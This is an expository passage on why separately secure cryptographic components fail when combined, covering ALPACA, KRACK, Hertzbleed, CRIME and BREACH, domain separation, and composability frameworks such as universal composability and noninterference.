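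An attack on RSA encryption could also produce forged signatures, because RSA uses the same private-key operation for decrypting and signing. Aviram and colleagues calculated that an attacker who spent about $9.5 million on computing could use an SSLv2 server to forge a signature for QUIC, a newer protocol from Google. The attacker could then impersonate the site indefinitely, even if the site had never supported QUIC.

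### ALPACA: one certificate for several applications

A server's certificate names a site, such as www.bank.com, but not an application, such as web or mail, or a port (the number that distinguishes services on one machine). Many organisations buy a wildcard certificate, which is valid for every name of the form *something*.bank.com, and install it on several servers. *ALPACA* (Brinkmann, Dresen and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when an attacker redirects a browser's connection from one of these servers to another.

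Suppose Alice is logged in to her bank's website and opens a page belonging to Eve, who also controls the network between Alice and the bank.

1. A script in Eve's page makes Alice's browser send a request to www.bank.com. Eve writes the body of the request, and the browser adds Alice's cookie.
2. Eve redirects the connection to the bank's file server, which presents the wildcard certificate. The browser accepts it and completes the handshake.
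3. The file server uses FTP, an old protocol for transferring files, and reads the request line by line as FTP commands. It returns errors for the web headers and then executes the commands that Eve put in the body.

Eve can use these commands to make the server open a port for receiving a file. She redirects a second request to that port, and the server stores the whole request, including the cookie, where she can read it. She can also place a file containing a script on the server beforehand and have the server return it. The browser then runs the script as if it came from the bank's website. Alternatively, she can put the script in an invalid command, which the server repeats in an error message.

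Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that each component "functions as expected", which makes ALPACA a much purer example than DROWN of sound mechanisms failing in combination. Standards even require some of the behaviour that helps Eve. The standard for sending mail forbids a server to disconnect because of an unknown command, and IMAP, a protocol for reading mail, requires the server to repeat part of each command in its reply. In some variants of the attack, the browser was the component closest to being weak, because Internet Explorer and the old version of Edge would search a malformed response for a web page and run any script they found. But the two attacks that used FTP file transfers worked in all seven browsers tested.

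TLS guaranteed only that the server had a certificate for the right name, and no other component was responsible for ensuring that a connection meant for a website ended at a web server. APNIC's *ALPACA attack* (2021) points out that adding TLS to an old service can therefore weaken the security of existing ones. Without TLS, a file server could not have completed the browser's handshake.

In the laboratory, Brinkmann and colleagues found that 13 of 25 mail and file servers were exploitable with at least one browser. One of the 13 was an outdated version included for comparison. The researchers then scanned the internet between July and October 2020 and found 1,441,628 web servers whose connections an attacker could redirect to a mail or file server with an acceptable certificate. For most of these web servers, redirection alone would not have allowed any harm that the researchers could demonstrate.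 A better measure of the risk is the 114,197 web servers that shared a certificate name with a mail or file server of an exploitable type.

### Adding a purpose label

Eve's trick with the order reference fails if Alice's software labels whatever it signs with its purpose. Without labels, Alice signs the same text in both protocols:

```
login:  Alice, Bob, 7351
order:  Alice, Bob, 7351
```

With labels, the signed texts differ:

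```
login:  login-v1, Alice, Bob, 7351
order:  order-v1, Alice, Bob, 7351
```

Bob now rejects the signature from the shop because it covers the wrong label. This is domain separation, which means deriving keys or marking signed messages so that those made for one purpose are invalid for any other. Alice's software must itself add the label to the text it signs, and Bob's must check it. A label gives no protection if a third protocol lets strangers choose the whole text that Alice signs, because Eve could submit text that already begins with "login-v1".

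A designer can also derive a separate key for each purpose from one stored secret, using a function like the PRF in TLS:

```
login key = PRF(stored secret, "login")
order key = PRF(stored secret, "order")
```

TLS already has a kind of purpose label that could stop ALPACA. In an extension called Application-Layer Protocol Negotiation (ALPN), the client lists the application protocols it is willing to use, and a server that supports none of them is supposed to abort the handshake. If the bank's file server followed this rule, it would refuse a browser that offered only web protocols. Brinkmann and colleagues found that in 2020, 72.5% of web servers supported ALPN but less than 1.3% disconnected when no protocol matched, and virtually no mail or file servers enforced the rule. Even strict enforcement cannot separate two services that use the same protocol and host name on different ports.

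Labels would not have stopped DROWN, because an SSLv2 server decrypts whatever it receives and replies before it could check a label, and no one was going to redesign SSLv2 to include labels. The operator has to give the SSLv2 service its own key or switch it off. OpenSSL's developers responded by making it impossible to configure a server to be vulnerable to the attack.

### The disjoint encryption theorem

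Guttman and Thayer (2000), in *Protocol Independence through Disjoint Encryption*, proved that this kind of separation is sufficient under stated conditions. They call the protocol under study primary and those that run alongside it secondary. If the conditions hold, running the secondary protocols does not prevent the primary protocol from achieving any secrecy or authentication goal that it achieves alone.

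The simplest condition would be that no encrypted item ever appears in both protocols, where a signature counts as encryption with a private key. That would rule out harmless sharing of certificates, so Guttman and Thayer allow an encrypted item to appear in both if two requirements are met:

- If the primary protocol accepts the item, the secondary protocol must not create it or build it into a new message. It may pass on a copy that it received.
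- If the secondary protocol receives the item from the primary one, and the item contains a private value, the secondary protocol must not send that value out again in a new form, either in the clear or encrypted differently.

Two protocols that share no keys automatically satisfy both requirements. The theorem guarantees the security of only the primary protocol, so a designer who wants to protect both has to swap their roles and check the requirements again.

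Guttman and Thayer apply the theorem to the Neuman–Stubblebine protocol, which has two parts. In the first, a key server issues a session key *K* for Alice and Bob, along with a ticket that contains *K* encrypted for Bob. Bob sends Alice a nonce, and she proves that she has *K* by returning the nonce encrypted with it. In the second, Alice later sends Bob the same ticket and a nonce of her own, and he returns her nonce encrypted with *K*.

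In the second part, Bob therefore creates the same kind of item he accepts in the first, which violates the first requirement. Eve can start the first part in Alice's name, intercept the ticket and receive Bob's nonce. She then opens the second part with the ticket and submits Bob's nonce as her own. Bob encrypts it for her, and she uses his answer to finish the first part. Bob believes he has authenticated Alice, who was not involved.

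In the corrected version, Bob encrypts both nonces together, and Alice's reply includes her name. The ticket is now the only encrypted item that appears in both parts, and the second part neither creates tickets nor reveals their contents. The theorem then guarantees that the second part cannot undermine the first, although both still use *K*.

The proof assumes a free algebra, in which two messages are equal only if they were built from the same pieces in the same way, and an attacker can alter an encrypted message only by decrypting it with the right key. Real systems can break this assumption. If an analyst models the shop's order reference as a single indivisible value, "Alice" followed by a reference can never equal "Alice" followed by "Bob" and a nonce, so the two protocols look disjoint. In the software, both are the same string of characters. DROWN breaks the assumption differently,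 because the attacker multiplies ciphertexts that he cannot decrypt. *Protocol indepedence through disjoint encryption under Exclusive-OR* (Malladi, 2010) proves a similar result for protocols that use XOR, but each such operation needs its own proof.

### What separation costs

Guttman and Thayer concede that using different keys "may be expensive or difficult to arrange". Each key must be stored, and a public key also needs a certificate, which has to be renewed. Aviram and colleagues note that organisations often reuse a key across certificates for good reasons, such as simplifying load balancing. Brinkmann and colleagues say that to separate services by certificate, an organisation would have to give each service its own host name and stop using wildcard certificates. They consider this realistic only in the long term.

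It would not solve the whole problem, because an active attacker can still use any certificate with a matching name. Browsers also send the same cookies to different ports on a host, and sometimes to related host names, whatever certificates those services have.

These are good arguments against relying on separate certificates, but they don't justify using one key without any separation. A label adds a few bytes to a message, and derived keys need only one stored secret. ALPN needs no new certificates, and a server can enforce it for clients that send it while still accepting older clients that do not. A separate key is hard to avoid only when one of the protocols cannot be changed, or when it acts on a message before checking the label, as SSLv2 does. A manufacturer that designs every protocol on a device, including a chip that signs several kinds of report with one device key, can add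 labels from the start with almost no extra work. Adding them later is harder, because every verifier already in use must be updated to reject the unlabelled messages it now accepts.

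## Components that share state or hardware

In the attacks described so far, a receiver took a genuine message as proof of something its sender never meant. A combination can also fail because two components share a counter, clock, memory or power supply, even when every message reaches the right party and both sides understand it correctly. A security proof covers a model, a simplified description that omits parts of the system. If the model of one component omits the other, the proof cannot rule out harm that passes through whatever they share.

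### KRACK: a counter that started again

WPA2, the usual protection for Wi-Fi networks, consists of a handshake, which gives a client and an access point a fresh session key, and a cipher, which encrypts their packets with that key. In 2017 Vanhoef and Piessens, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, showed that the handshake could make the cipher unsafe. Their attack became known as KRACK. The handshake has four messages:

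1. The access point sends a random nonce.
2. The client replies with a nonce of its own. Both sides can now derive the session key from the two nonces and a secret they already share, which on a home network comes from the password.
3. The access point confirms that it has the key.
4. The client confirms this too, installs the key and starts sending encrypted data.

The cipher numbers each packet and XORs its data with a keystream computed from the session key and the packet number. The packet number is the cipher's nonce, so it must never repeat under the same key, for the same reason that nobody may use a one-time pad twice. Installing a key resets the packet number to its starting value, which is correct for a new key.

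Radio links lose messages, so the access point sends message 3 again if message 4 does not arrive. The new copy has a higher counter, so the client can tell that it is not a replay. The client answers and installs the same key again, which resets the packet number.

An attacker can cause this deliberately. He copies the network onto another radio channel, gets the client to connect there and relays packets in both directions. He cannot read them, but he can block message 4. The client considers the handshake complete and sends its first data packet. When the access point repeats message 3, the attacker lets it through, and the client's next data packet has the same number as its first:

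```
before:  keystream(key, 1) XOR first data
after:   keystream(key, 1) XOR later data
```

If the attacker knows what one of these packets contains, he can compute the keystream and read the other. Reinstallation also resets the counter that the client uses to reject old packets, so the attacker can replay them to the client. *Release the Kraken* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2018) adds that against two Wi-Fi ciphers, he can recover an authentication key and forge packets. He never learns the password or the session key. The reset can also happen without an attacker if radio noise destroys message 4.

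The handshake and the cipher in WPA2 each had a security proof. As *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) recounts, He, Sundararajan and colleagues proved in 2005 that the handshake produces a strong, secret key even if an attacker tampers with messages and replays them. Other cryptographers had proved that the cipher is secure as long as its nonces never repeat. The KRACK attack contradicts neither result. Neither proof included the requirement that a client install each key only once, because the model of the handshake did not cover installation. The handshake could therefore reinstall a key and reset the counter that kept the cipher's nonces from repeating, so even a client that correctly followed the standard was vulnerable.

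The Wi-Fi standard included a sensibleQprecaution that made the attack worse on some devices: it suggested that clients clear the key from memory after installing it. The Wi-Fi program on Linux and Android apparently followed this suggestion, and when message 3 arrived again, it installed the cleared memory as the key. This key was all zeros, so anyone nearby could decrypt the traffic. About half of all Android devices had this flaw when the researchers disclosed it.

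The repair made each device install a key only once and needed no change to the messages. Access points also distribute a group key, which protects broadcasts to all clients, and they can send it either in handshake messages or in messages that manage a client's sleep mode. In 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens bypassed the official countermeasure by combining the two delivery methods. They let the victim install a new group key, then tricked it into reinstalling an older one.

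### Hertzbleed: fixed cycles, variable seconds

Cryptographers have known since 1996 about timing attacks, which use a program's running time to learn its secrets. Their main defence is constant-time programming, which uses only instructions that take equally long whatever data they process, so the running time should not depend on the secrets. *Hertzbleed* (Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues, 2022) showed that this reasoning fails on modern Intel and AMD processors.

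These instructions take a fixed number of clock cycles, but each cycle takes longer when the processor reaches its power or heat limit and lowers its frequency. A computation of 4 billion cycles takes 1 second at 4.0 GHz and about 1.026 seconds at 3.9 GHz, although a cycle counter would show the same total for both. The processor draws more power when the data contain more ones and when more bits change from one value to the next.

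To test this, Wang and colleagues ran the same shift instructions in a loop on every core of an Intel i7-9700 processor and changed only the input, which contained 16, 32 or 48 ones. The processor alternated between 4.3 and 4.4 GHz each time, but it spent longer at the lower frequency when the input had more ones. In similar tests with another instruction, increasing the number of ones from 0 to 64 raised the power draw by only about one watt.

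Such small differences are hard to exploit because the frequency reflects the average power over millions of cycles. An attacker therefore needs a program in which one secret bit affects a very large number of operations. Wang and colleagues found one in SIKE, a key-agreement method designed to withstand quantum computers. They attacked two implementations, Cloudflare's CIRCL and Microsoft's PQCrypto-SIDH, both written to run in constant time.

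A SIKE server has a secret key, 378 bits long in the version tested, and uses it bit by bit to combine client-supplied points on an elliptic curve. The program stores each point as a pair of numbers. An attacker who already knows the earlier bits can choose the points so that the program produces the pair (0, 0) if the next bit differs from the one before it. This pair represents no point, and the formula for adding points returns (0, 0) whenever one of its inputs is (0, 0), so the program does most of its remaining work on zeros. The processor then draws less power, runs at a higher frequency and finishes sooner. If the two bits are equal, the program works on ordinary large numbers and takes its usual time.

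Wang and colleagues first compared pairs of keys that differed only in the target bit, which confirmed that the zeros caused the change in frequency. They then attacked a server from another machine on the same network. For each bit of the key, the attacking machine sent CIRCL 300 simultaneous requests and measured how long all the replies took to arrive. The replies took at most 660.2 milliseconds if the program got stuck and at least 662.5 if it did not. Because the difference is about a third of one percent, they repeated the measurement 400 times per bit, discarded outliers and took the median. They found the last 14 bits by trying every possibility. Recovering the whole key took 36 hours for CIRCL and 89 hours for PQCrypto-SIDH, which needed 1,000 requests at a time.

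The attack did not invalidate SIKE's security proof. At the end of the computation, the server checks whether the client formed its message properly, and it rejects all of the attacker's messages. But by then the server has already done the slow part of the work, and the proof did not cover how long that work takes. The constant-time code also worked as far as its programmers could control, since the number of cycles stayed the same. Semiconductor Engineering's *Hertzbleed* suggests calling such code "constant cycle" instead. The code relied on the assumption that the data do not affect the length of a cycle, which power management made false.

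On their page *Hertzbleed Attack*, the researchers say this is not a bug, because frequency scaling is a feature that keeps processors within their limits. To their knowledge, neither Intel nor AMD planned to change its processors' microcode, the low-level code that a manufacturer can update. Intel published guidance for programmers instead. Cloudflare and Microsoft changed their own software to check the client's points before using them. The check slows the server's part of the exchange by 5% in CIRCL and 11% in PQCrypto-SIDH.

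That check protects only SIKE. Turning off the processor's "turbo" mode usually protects other programs too, but it slows the machine considerably and does not always work. Wang and colleagues cite *Frequency Throttling Side-Channel Attack* (2022), in which Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues extracted keys for the AES cipher after lowering a processor's power limits far below normal. The attacker needed administrative privileges to do this.

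Hertzbleed matters more as a refutation of constant-time programming than as a threat to most users. The researchers told most users they probably had nothing to worry about. The original target, SIKE, is obsolete because cryptographers have since broken it by purely mathematical means. But a follow-up paper by Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues, *DVFS Frequently Leaks Secrets*, extended the attack to constant-time implementations of the signature scheme ECDSA and the encryption scheme Classic McEliece. It also showed that a processor's frequency can reveal what its graphics unit is computing, which let a malicious web page in Chrome read pixels from another site embedded in the page.

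### CRIME and BREACH: compression before encryption

Encryption normally hides everything about a message except its length. This is often harmless, but compression makes the length depend on the content, because a compressor replaces repeated text with a short reference to the earlier copy. An attacker who can add text to a message containing a secret can therefore use the length to test guesses about the secret.

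Suppose that a message contains the secret "token=7f3a", that the attacker can add a guess later in the same message, and that the compressor writes each reference as a single character, shown here as @. The attacker tries different first characters for the token:

```
token=7f3a ... token=6    becomes    token=7f3a ... @6
token=7f3a ... token=7    becomes    token=7f3a ... @
```

The second message is one character shorter, and encryption does not hide the difference. The attacker knows that the token starts with 7 and can guess the next character. If there are 16 possible characters, he needs at most 4 × 16 = 64 guesses for the four-character token. Without the leak, he might have to try all 65,536 combinations. Real compressors give a less clear signal, but the principle is the same.

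*BREACH*, by Gluck, Harris and Prado, recounts that Duong and Rizzo demonstrated this attack, called CRIME, at a conference in 2012. They added text to a victim's web requests, which TLS could compress before encrypting, and recovered the login cookie. Switching off TLS compression stopped the attack and caused little disruption, since few sites used it. BREACH then applied the technique to HTTP's separate and much more common compression of the web pages that servers send back. According to the BREACH page *SSL, Gone in 30 Seconds*, a paper had described this general type of attack ten years before CRIME.

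The cipher and the compressor both work correctly here, but neither is designed to hide the length of the data. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, lists several remedies for BREACH, including switching off HTTP compression, adding random bytes to obscure the length and keeping secrets apart from text that users supply. A server can also XOR the secret with a new random value for each request, so that an attacker's guesses have no fixed string to match.

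### Checking the variables in a proof

A reviewer can look for failures of this kind by asking two questions about a proof:

- For every variable in the proof, who else can change it?
- For every variable that the proof omits, who can observe it?

The packet number in WPA2 is a variable in the cipher's proof, and the handshake can also change it. Finding what else can change such a variable mostly means searching the code or the standard for everything that writes to it. Vanhoef discovered KRACK in much this way, although he was not looking for it. While checking claims about the OpenBSD operating system for another paper, he noticed the function call that installs the key and wondered what would happen if it ran twice.

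The search has to include every component that writes to the shared state, as the attack through sleep-mode messages showed. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* therefore models the four-way handshake, the group-key handshake, sleep mode and data encryption together. This model was the first detailed enough to detect KRACK, and its analysis gave the first formal argument that the patched protocol meets its security claims.

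It is more practical to start with what an attacker can measure, such as the size of a reply or the time it takes to arrive, and work backwards through everything that affects it than to ask who can observe each variable a model omits. A model leaves out almost everything about a real machine. In CRIME, the size of a message depends on the compressor's output, which depends on the secret. In Hertzbleed, the time a computation takes depends on the processor's frequency, which depends on its power use, which depends on the data.

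Newer Intel-compatible processors can stay within their limits in ways other than changing frequency. *Scheduled Disclosure* (Chun, Siu and Paccagnella, 2025) shows how to turn differences in power into differences in time without frequency scaling. On those processors, a defence that only holds the frequency constant would leave another path from the data to the running time, which a reviewer could miss.

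## What composability proofs guarantee and what they assume

The proofs for the WPA2 handshake and its cipher were both correct, but neither covered what happened when the two ran together. To avoid such gaps, cryptographers have looked for a definition of security that an analyst can check for one protocol at a time and that still holds whatever else is running. The best-known framework of this kind is universal composability (UC), which Canetti introduced in *Universally Composable Security* (2001) and has since revised several times.

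### The real world and the ideal world

UC compares a protocol with an imaginary trusted party. If Alice and Bob had a perfectly honest courier, Alice could give him her message and he could take it to Bob. UC turns the courier into a program called an ideal functionality, which defines what the protocol should achieve and what it may reveal. A functionality for a secure channel could work like this:

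1. Alice gives the functionality a message *m*.
2. The functionality tells the attacker how long *m* is, and nothing else.
3. When the attacker permits it, the functionality gives *m* to Bob.

No such courier exists, so in the real world Alice and Bob run a protocol π that exchanges keys and encrypts the message. The definition adds three more programs:

- The adversary *A* attacks the real protocol. It reads and delays messages and can take over participants.
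- The simulator *S* attacks the ideal functionality *F*. Using only what *F* reveals, it has to produce everything that *A* would have produced in a real attack.
- The environment *Z* represents everything else, including users, other protocols and other attackers. It chooses Alice's and Bob's inputs, sees their outputs and exchanges information with the attacker at any time. At the end it outputs 1 or 0 as its guess about which world it is in.

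The protocol π UC-realises *F* if the following holds:

```
for every A there is an S such that for every Z:
    EXEC(π, A, Z) ≈ EXEC(F, S, Z)
```

EXEC is the bit that *Z* outputs. The sign ≈ means that the probability of a 1 differs between the two worlds by at most a negligible amount, one that shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in the key length as keys get longer. All the programs must run in feasible (polynomial) time. In other words, whatever an attacker can do to the protocol, some attacker could also have done to the courier. Since *F* allows only what its author considers acceptable, the protocol is as secure as *F*.

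The definition requires a simulator for every adversary, but a proof only needs to construct one for the dummy adversary, which just passes messages between *Z* and the protocol. Canetti shows that this simulator can be turned into one for any other adversary, because *Z* can run that adversary's strategy itself.

### Why the environment can act during a run

In an older definition, which guarantees security only if runs do not overlap, the environment can communicate with the attacker before and after a run but not during it. The key exchange that answers "yes" to a correct guess of the key and "no" to a wrong one shows why this matters. Its ideal functionality picks a random key *k*, gives it to Alice and Bob and tells the attacker only that they now have a key. The environment sees Alice's and Bob's outputs, so it knows *k* and can run this test:

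1. It tosses a coin. For heads it gives the attacker *k*, and for tails a random string of the same length.
2. The attacker sends the string to Bob and reports his reply.
3. The environment outputs 1 if the reply is correct.

In the real world Bob knows the key, so the environment practically always outputs 1. The ideal functionality does not answer guesses, so the simulator has to make up Bob's reply. It has never seen *k*, and both strings look random to it, so it is right only half the time. The probability that the environment outputs 1 therefore differs by about one half between the two worlds, which is not negligible, so the protocol fails the UC definition. Under the older definition the environment could not run this test, because it could not pass the key to the attacker while Bob was still answering. Canetti notes that even some prominent definitions designed for key exchange do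 not exclude this protocol.

### Replacing one part of a system

The composition theorem concerns a protocol ρ that calls an ideal functionality *F* as a subroutine. If π UC-realises *F*, then no environment can detect the difference when every copy of *F* is replaced with a copy of π. So if ρ with *F* realises another functionality *G*, then ρ with π does too.

Take a channel for a single message. Alice and Bob get a random key *k* from the ideal key exchange, and Alice sends *c* = *m* XOR *k* over a connection that others can read and delay but not alter. A cryptographer can prove the real version secure in three steps:

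1. She proves that this protocol realises the secure channel. The simulator knows only the length of *m*, so it shows the environment a random string of that length in place of the ciphertext. The real ciphertext comes from a one-time pad, so it is also a random string, and the environment cannot tell the difference even though it chose *m*.
2. She proves that a real key-exchange protocol realises the ideal key exchange, without considering what anyone will do with the key. According to Canetti, such proofs exist for the standard ISO 9798-3 and for IKEv2, which sets up keys for the internet security standard IPsec.
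3. She applies the theorem, which guarantees that the channel is still secure when the real key exchange replaces the ideal one.

Nobody has to analyse the key exchange and the encryption together. The key exchange that lets an attacker check guesses would have failed in step 2, before anyone combined it with a cipher.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some environment *Z* can distinguish the finished channel from the version with the ideal key exchange. A second environment, *Z*′, can then run *Z* and the encryption protocol internally and pass only the key-exchange traffic outside. *Z* interacts with the finished channel if the key exchange outside is the real one, and with the ideal version if it is the ideal one with its simulator. Since *Z* can distinguish the two channels, *Z*′ can distinguish the two key exchanges. This contradicts step 2, because the definition covers every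 environment, including one that contains the rest of the system.

The proof replaces the *n* sessions one at a time. An environment that distinguishes the first system from the last with advantage ε must gain at least ε/*n* from at least one replacement. So if no environment can gain more than 2^−80 from one replacement, its total advantage after a million replacements (about 2^20) is at most about 2^−60.

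UC security is a demanding definition, but Canetti shows that a weaker one would not be enough, because any definition that guarantees this kind of replacement inside every larger protocol implies UC security.

### State that sessions share

The theorem requires each session's internal state to be isolated from the rest of the system. The rest of the system may give inputs to a subroutine's top-level program and receive its outputs, but may not access anything beneath that program. WPA2 does not meet this requirement, because the handshake could reset the cipher's packet counter. An analyst treating the cipher as a separate subroutine would have had to notice this before applying the theorem.

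Long-term keys also violate the condition, since a server typically uses one signing key for all its sessions. Canetti and Rabin addressed this in 2003 with joint-state UC, in which the analyst must show that the shared component, as the sessions use it, behaves like a separate copy for each session. Sessions that share a signing key can do this by including a unique session identifier in every text they sign and rejecting signatures with the wrong identifier. This is domain separation between sessions rather than between protocols, and it protects a session only from interference by other sessions that follow the same rule.

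Global UC, which Canetti, Dodis, Pass and Walfish published in 2007, drops that restriction. It treats the shared component as a service that any protocol, even a hostile one, can use, and gives the environment direct access to it. This is closer to how real keys and hardware work, but it makes proofs harder because the simulator can no longer choose the component's behaviour.

### Why some tasks need trusted setup

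Simulators often depend on such control, and without it some tasks are impossible to realise under UC. The standard example is a commitment, the digital sealed envelope from the auction. The ideal functionality takes a bid from the bidder, notifies the receiver, and reveals the bid when the bidder asks. This would prevent a rival from bidding one more than Alice, because he would have to submit his own bid without knowing hers.

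Canetti and Fischlin proved in 2001 that no two-party protocol can realise the commitment functionality with only an authenticated connection. Suppose Eve commits to a bid. The simulator has to enter her bid into the functionality straight away, so it must work out the bid from the messages she sends. Older proofs did this by rewinding, which means rerunning the attacker from an earlier point with different replies and comparing the results. A UC simulator cannot rewind the environment, which represents everything else running on the network. It has to extract the bid from the same messages that an honest receiver would see. But then a dishonest receiver could use the same method to read Alice's bid before she opens it, so the commitment would not be secret.

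The same impossibility applies to zero-knowledge proofs, joint coin tossing and almost every non-trivial deterministic function of two parties' secret inputs. It does not apply if a majority of the participants are honest, and encryption, signatures and secure channels are also unaffected. For the rest, designers usually add a trusted setup, which gives the simulator an advantage that no real participant has. Canetti describes two main kinds:

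- With a common random string, everybody uses a public string about which nobody has inside information. In the ideal world the simulator generates the string, so it can build in a trapdoor that lets it read commitments. The guarantee covers only other protocols that use the string in a prescribed way.
- With key registration, each participant proves to an authority that it has the secret key belonging to its public key. The simulator plays the authority and learns the secret keys. Protocols can then remain secure next to arbitrary others that use the same public keys.

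The second guarantee is consistent with the chosen protocol attack, in which Eve designs a new protocol to break any target that shares its keys. That attack works only if honest people use the same secret in both protocols. With key registration, the authority can choose the keys and withhold the secret ones even from their owners, so an honest participant has no secret to use in Eve's protocol.

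Another way around the impossibility is to give the simulator more computing time than any real attacker has. This requires no trusted setup, but the guarantee is meaningful only if the surrounding protocols can also withstand attackers with that much time. Some protocols that meet this weaker definition fail completely when two copies run at once.

### An error in the theorem

The framework needs to be checked as carefully as the proofs that use it. In *GNUC*, Hofheinz and Shoup (2011) argued that the composition theorem was strictly false in the 2005 version of UC. In their counterexample, program P takes a bit from the adversary and passes it to the environment, while program Q passes on the opposite bit. Q is a valid replacement for P because a simulator can flip the adversary's bit.

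Suppose that a larger protocol runs P if the environment chooses 0 and Q if it chooses 1. If Q replaces P, Q runs in both cases. To hide the change, the simulator must flip the bit in the first case but not in the second. In the 2005 framework, the two programs look the same from outside, so the simulator cannot determine which case it is in.

Hofheinz and Shoup also objected to how that version treated partly compromised machines. An attacker who took over only the subroutine that handles a participant's communications could send messages in the participant's name, yet the participant still counted as honest in the model. In their own framework, an attacker can take over a subroutine only by also taking over every program above it. They said none of their objections revealed a gap in the security proof of an existing protocol, so the practical damage was small. But the theorem had been a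 standard tool for years by then, and its conditions are evidently easy to get slightly wrong.

### Attested processors as shared setup

Trusted hardware seems a natural way to provide setup. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine and can attest to what it runs. *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors*, by Pass, Shi and Tramèr, models such processors in UC. In their model, the processor runs a program on some inputs, hides the data from the machine's owner, and signs the program together with its output. Everybody can use the same processor for many applications, so it is a global setup rather than part of one protocol.

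Pass and colleagues proved that two parties cannot in general compute a joint result, such as which of two companies' secret bids wins, with UC security if only one party has a processor like this, though they can if both do. The researchers found this surprising at first, since one trusted machine that receives both bids and reveals only the winner would seem almost as good as the honest courier. The result shows only that attestation by itself cannot provide this guarantee, not that a cloud service with a single secure processor leaks its customers' data.

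The signatures make such proofs difficult. A simulator normally changes messages to keep them consistent with the simulation it presents to the environment, but it does not have the processor's signing key, so it must pass on signed outputs unchanged. Pass and colleagues solved this by adding a backdoor to the program that runs inside the processor. The program will sign any output for a caller who presents the right trapdoor, and the protocol ensures that only a simulator can have it. The simpler protocols that engineers would naturally write have no such backdoor, and there is no known proof that they are composable. In a real product, reviewers would have to check very carefully that attackers cannot obtain the trapdoor.

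For customers without secure processors, Pass and colleagues added a global reference string under which each participant has an identity key. The program reveals a participant's inputs to anyone who presents that key, so the simulator can extract the inputs of dishonest participants. In the real world, nobody learns an honest participant's key, including the participant. Many customers can then use one server's processor, and the amount of cryptography does not grow with the length of the computation.

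Small differences in hardware also determine whether two parties can compute a function fairly, meaning that a dishonest party cannot get the result and deny it to the other. If both parties have processors with trusted clocks, they can compute every function fairly. Without trusted clocks, they cannot. If only one party has a processor with a trusted clock, they can toss a coin fairly but still cannot compute every function fairly.

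Pass and colleagues do not claim that any existing chip meets their model. *A Formal Foundation for Secure Remote Execution of Enclaves* (Subramanyan, Sinha and colleagues, 2017) gives machine-checked proofs that Intel's SGX and the academic design Sanctum implement an abstract secure platform. These proofs hold only for specified types of attacker. To combine them with a UC proof, someone would also have to show that both models describe the same processor and the same attackers.

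### Feedback and noninterference

Information-flow researchers found a similar problem before UC existed. They divide a system's users into high users, who may see secrets, and low users, who may not. Noninterference requires that high users' actions not affect what low users see. In a system that behaves partly at random, this usually means that everything a low user sees is compatible with any secret input. McCullough showed in 1987 that two systems that each satisfy a property of this kind can leak once connected.

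Counting messages is enough to show how this can happen. Machine A receives secret messages from outside, and machines A and B also send each other random numbers of secret dummy messages. At midnight each machine tells the public whether the number of messages it handled that day was odd or even. Each announcement is harmless by itself, because one dummy more or less would have changed it. But suppose the day's traffic was this:

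```
A:  3 from outside + 4 to B + 2 from B = 9   odd
B:                   4 from A + 2 to A = 6   even
```

The traffic between the machines adds the same number to both totals, so the totals differ by the number of messages from outside. One announcement is "odd" and the other is "even", so the public can infer that an odd number of secret messages arrived.

The leak depends on feedback. If B sent its dummies to somebody else, its total would include a random number that A's total lacks, and comparing the announcements would reveal nothing. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives composition without feedback, and showed how to connect systems with feedback while preserving noninterference.

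McLean's *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (1994) explains why the usual theories of composition do not cover confidentiality. Engineers can check many requirements, such as a machine's temperature limit, by looking at one run at a time. But confidentiality requires other runs to be possible, so that a low-clearance user cannot tell which one happened. An implementation that removes some of the possible runs can therefore destroy confidentiality. For example, a specification that lets a system show the public any bit it likes is secure, but a program that always shows the secret bit also meets that specification.

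McLean worked out which properties survive when two systems that both have the property are connected:

| Property | Requirement | One-way connection | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | Any possible secret activity can occur alongside any possible public activity | Preserved | Preserved |
| Noninference | Erasing all secret activity from a possible run leaves another possible run | Preserved | Preserved |
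| Generalised noninterference | Public activity is compatible with any secret inputs | Preserved | Depends on the systems |
| Generalised noninference | The same public activity is possible with no secret inputs, though secret outputs may change | Preserved | Depends on the systems |

The two properties that survive feedback, noninference and separability, have drawbacks. Noninference excludes harmless systems that produce secret outputs without secret inputs, such as machines that send dummy outputs, and it can still let a secret input influence what the public sees. Separability is stricter and also prevents public information from affecting the secret side, so a user on the secret side could not read a public notice through the system. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) proposed another property, restrictiveness, that always survives when systems are connected.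 McLean considers separability simpler than restrictiveness and more secure than noninference.

Zakinthinos and Lee (1997) point out that there is often more than one way to make a policy precise. If components will exchange messages in both directions, the designer should choose a version that survives feedback, even if a weaker one would be adequate for each component. UC's definition is also designed to survive feedback. The older definition failed in the key exchange test because it did not allow for the environment taking the key from one part of the system and feeding it back into another.

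### What the ideal functionality leaves out

Within its model, a UC proof shows that a mechanism is safe to combine with others, which is much more than an ordinary proof offers. But it guarantees only the properties that the ideal functionality specifies, and some can be missing. For example, the functionality for a secure channel delivers Alice's message "when the attacker permits it". A protocol that never sends anything satisfies this, because the simulator can withhold permission. Canetti's framework can express delivery guarantees and time limits, but whoever writes the functionality has to include them.

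The channel functionality also leaks the length of each message to the attacker. This detail would have helped an analyst find the CRIME attack, in which compression made the length of a message depend on a login cookie. To prove that a browser keeps cookies secret over this channel, the analyst would have had to show that the lengths were harmless, which was impossible with compression enabled.

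Hertzbleed would have been much harder to find this way. The attack worked because the processor's power consumption affected its speed, and an ordinary functionality includes neither. An analyst can add such leaks to a UC model, since Canetti allows the attacker to receive side-channel information, but she must already know what leaks. The same goes for physical access. Pass and colleagues leave it to each processor's manufacturer to say which attacks the processor withstands, and their theorems assume that attackers stay within those limits.

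Writing the functionality can therefore be harder than proving that a protocol realises it. Canetti says that formulating the requirements is often the "hard part" of the analysis. The analyst must also deal at this stage with properties that no component guarantees. If a chip has three mechanisms and each realises its own functionality, the theorem allows the analyst to treat the chip as three ideal functionalities side by side. The theorem doesn't show whether the three together provide what the chip's designer wanted, and she can check this only after writing down her requirements.

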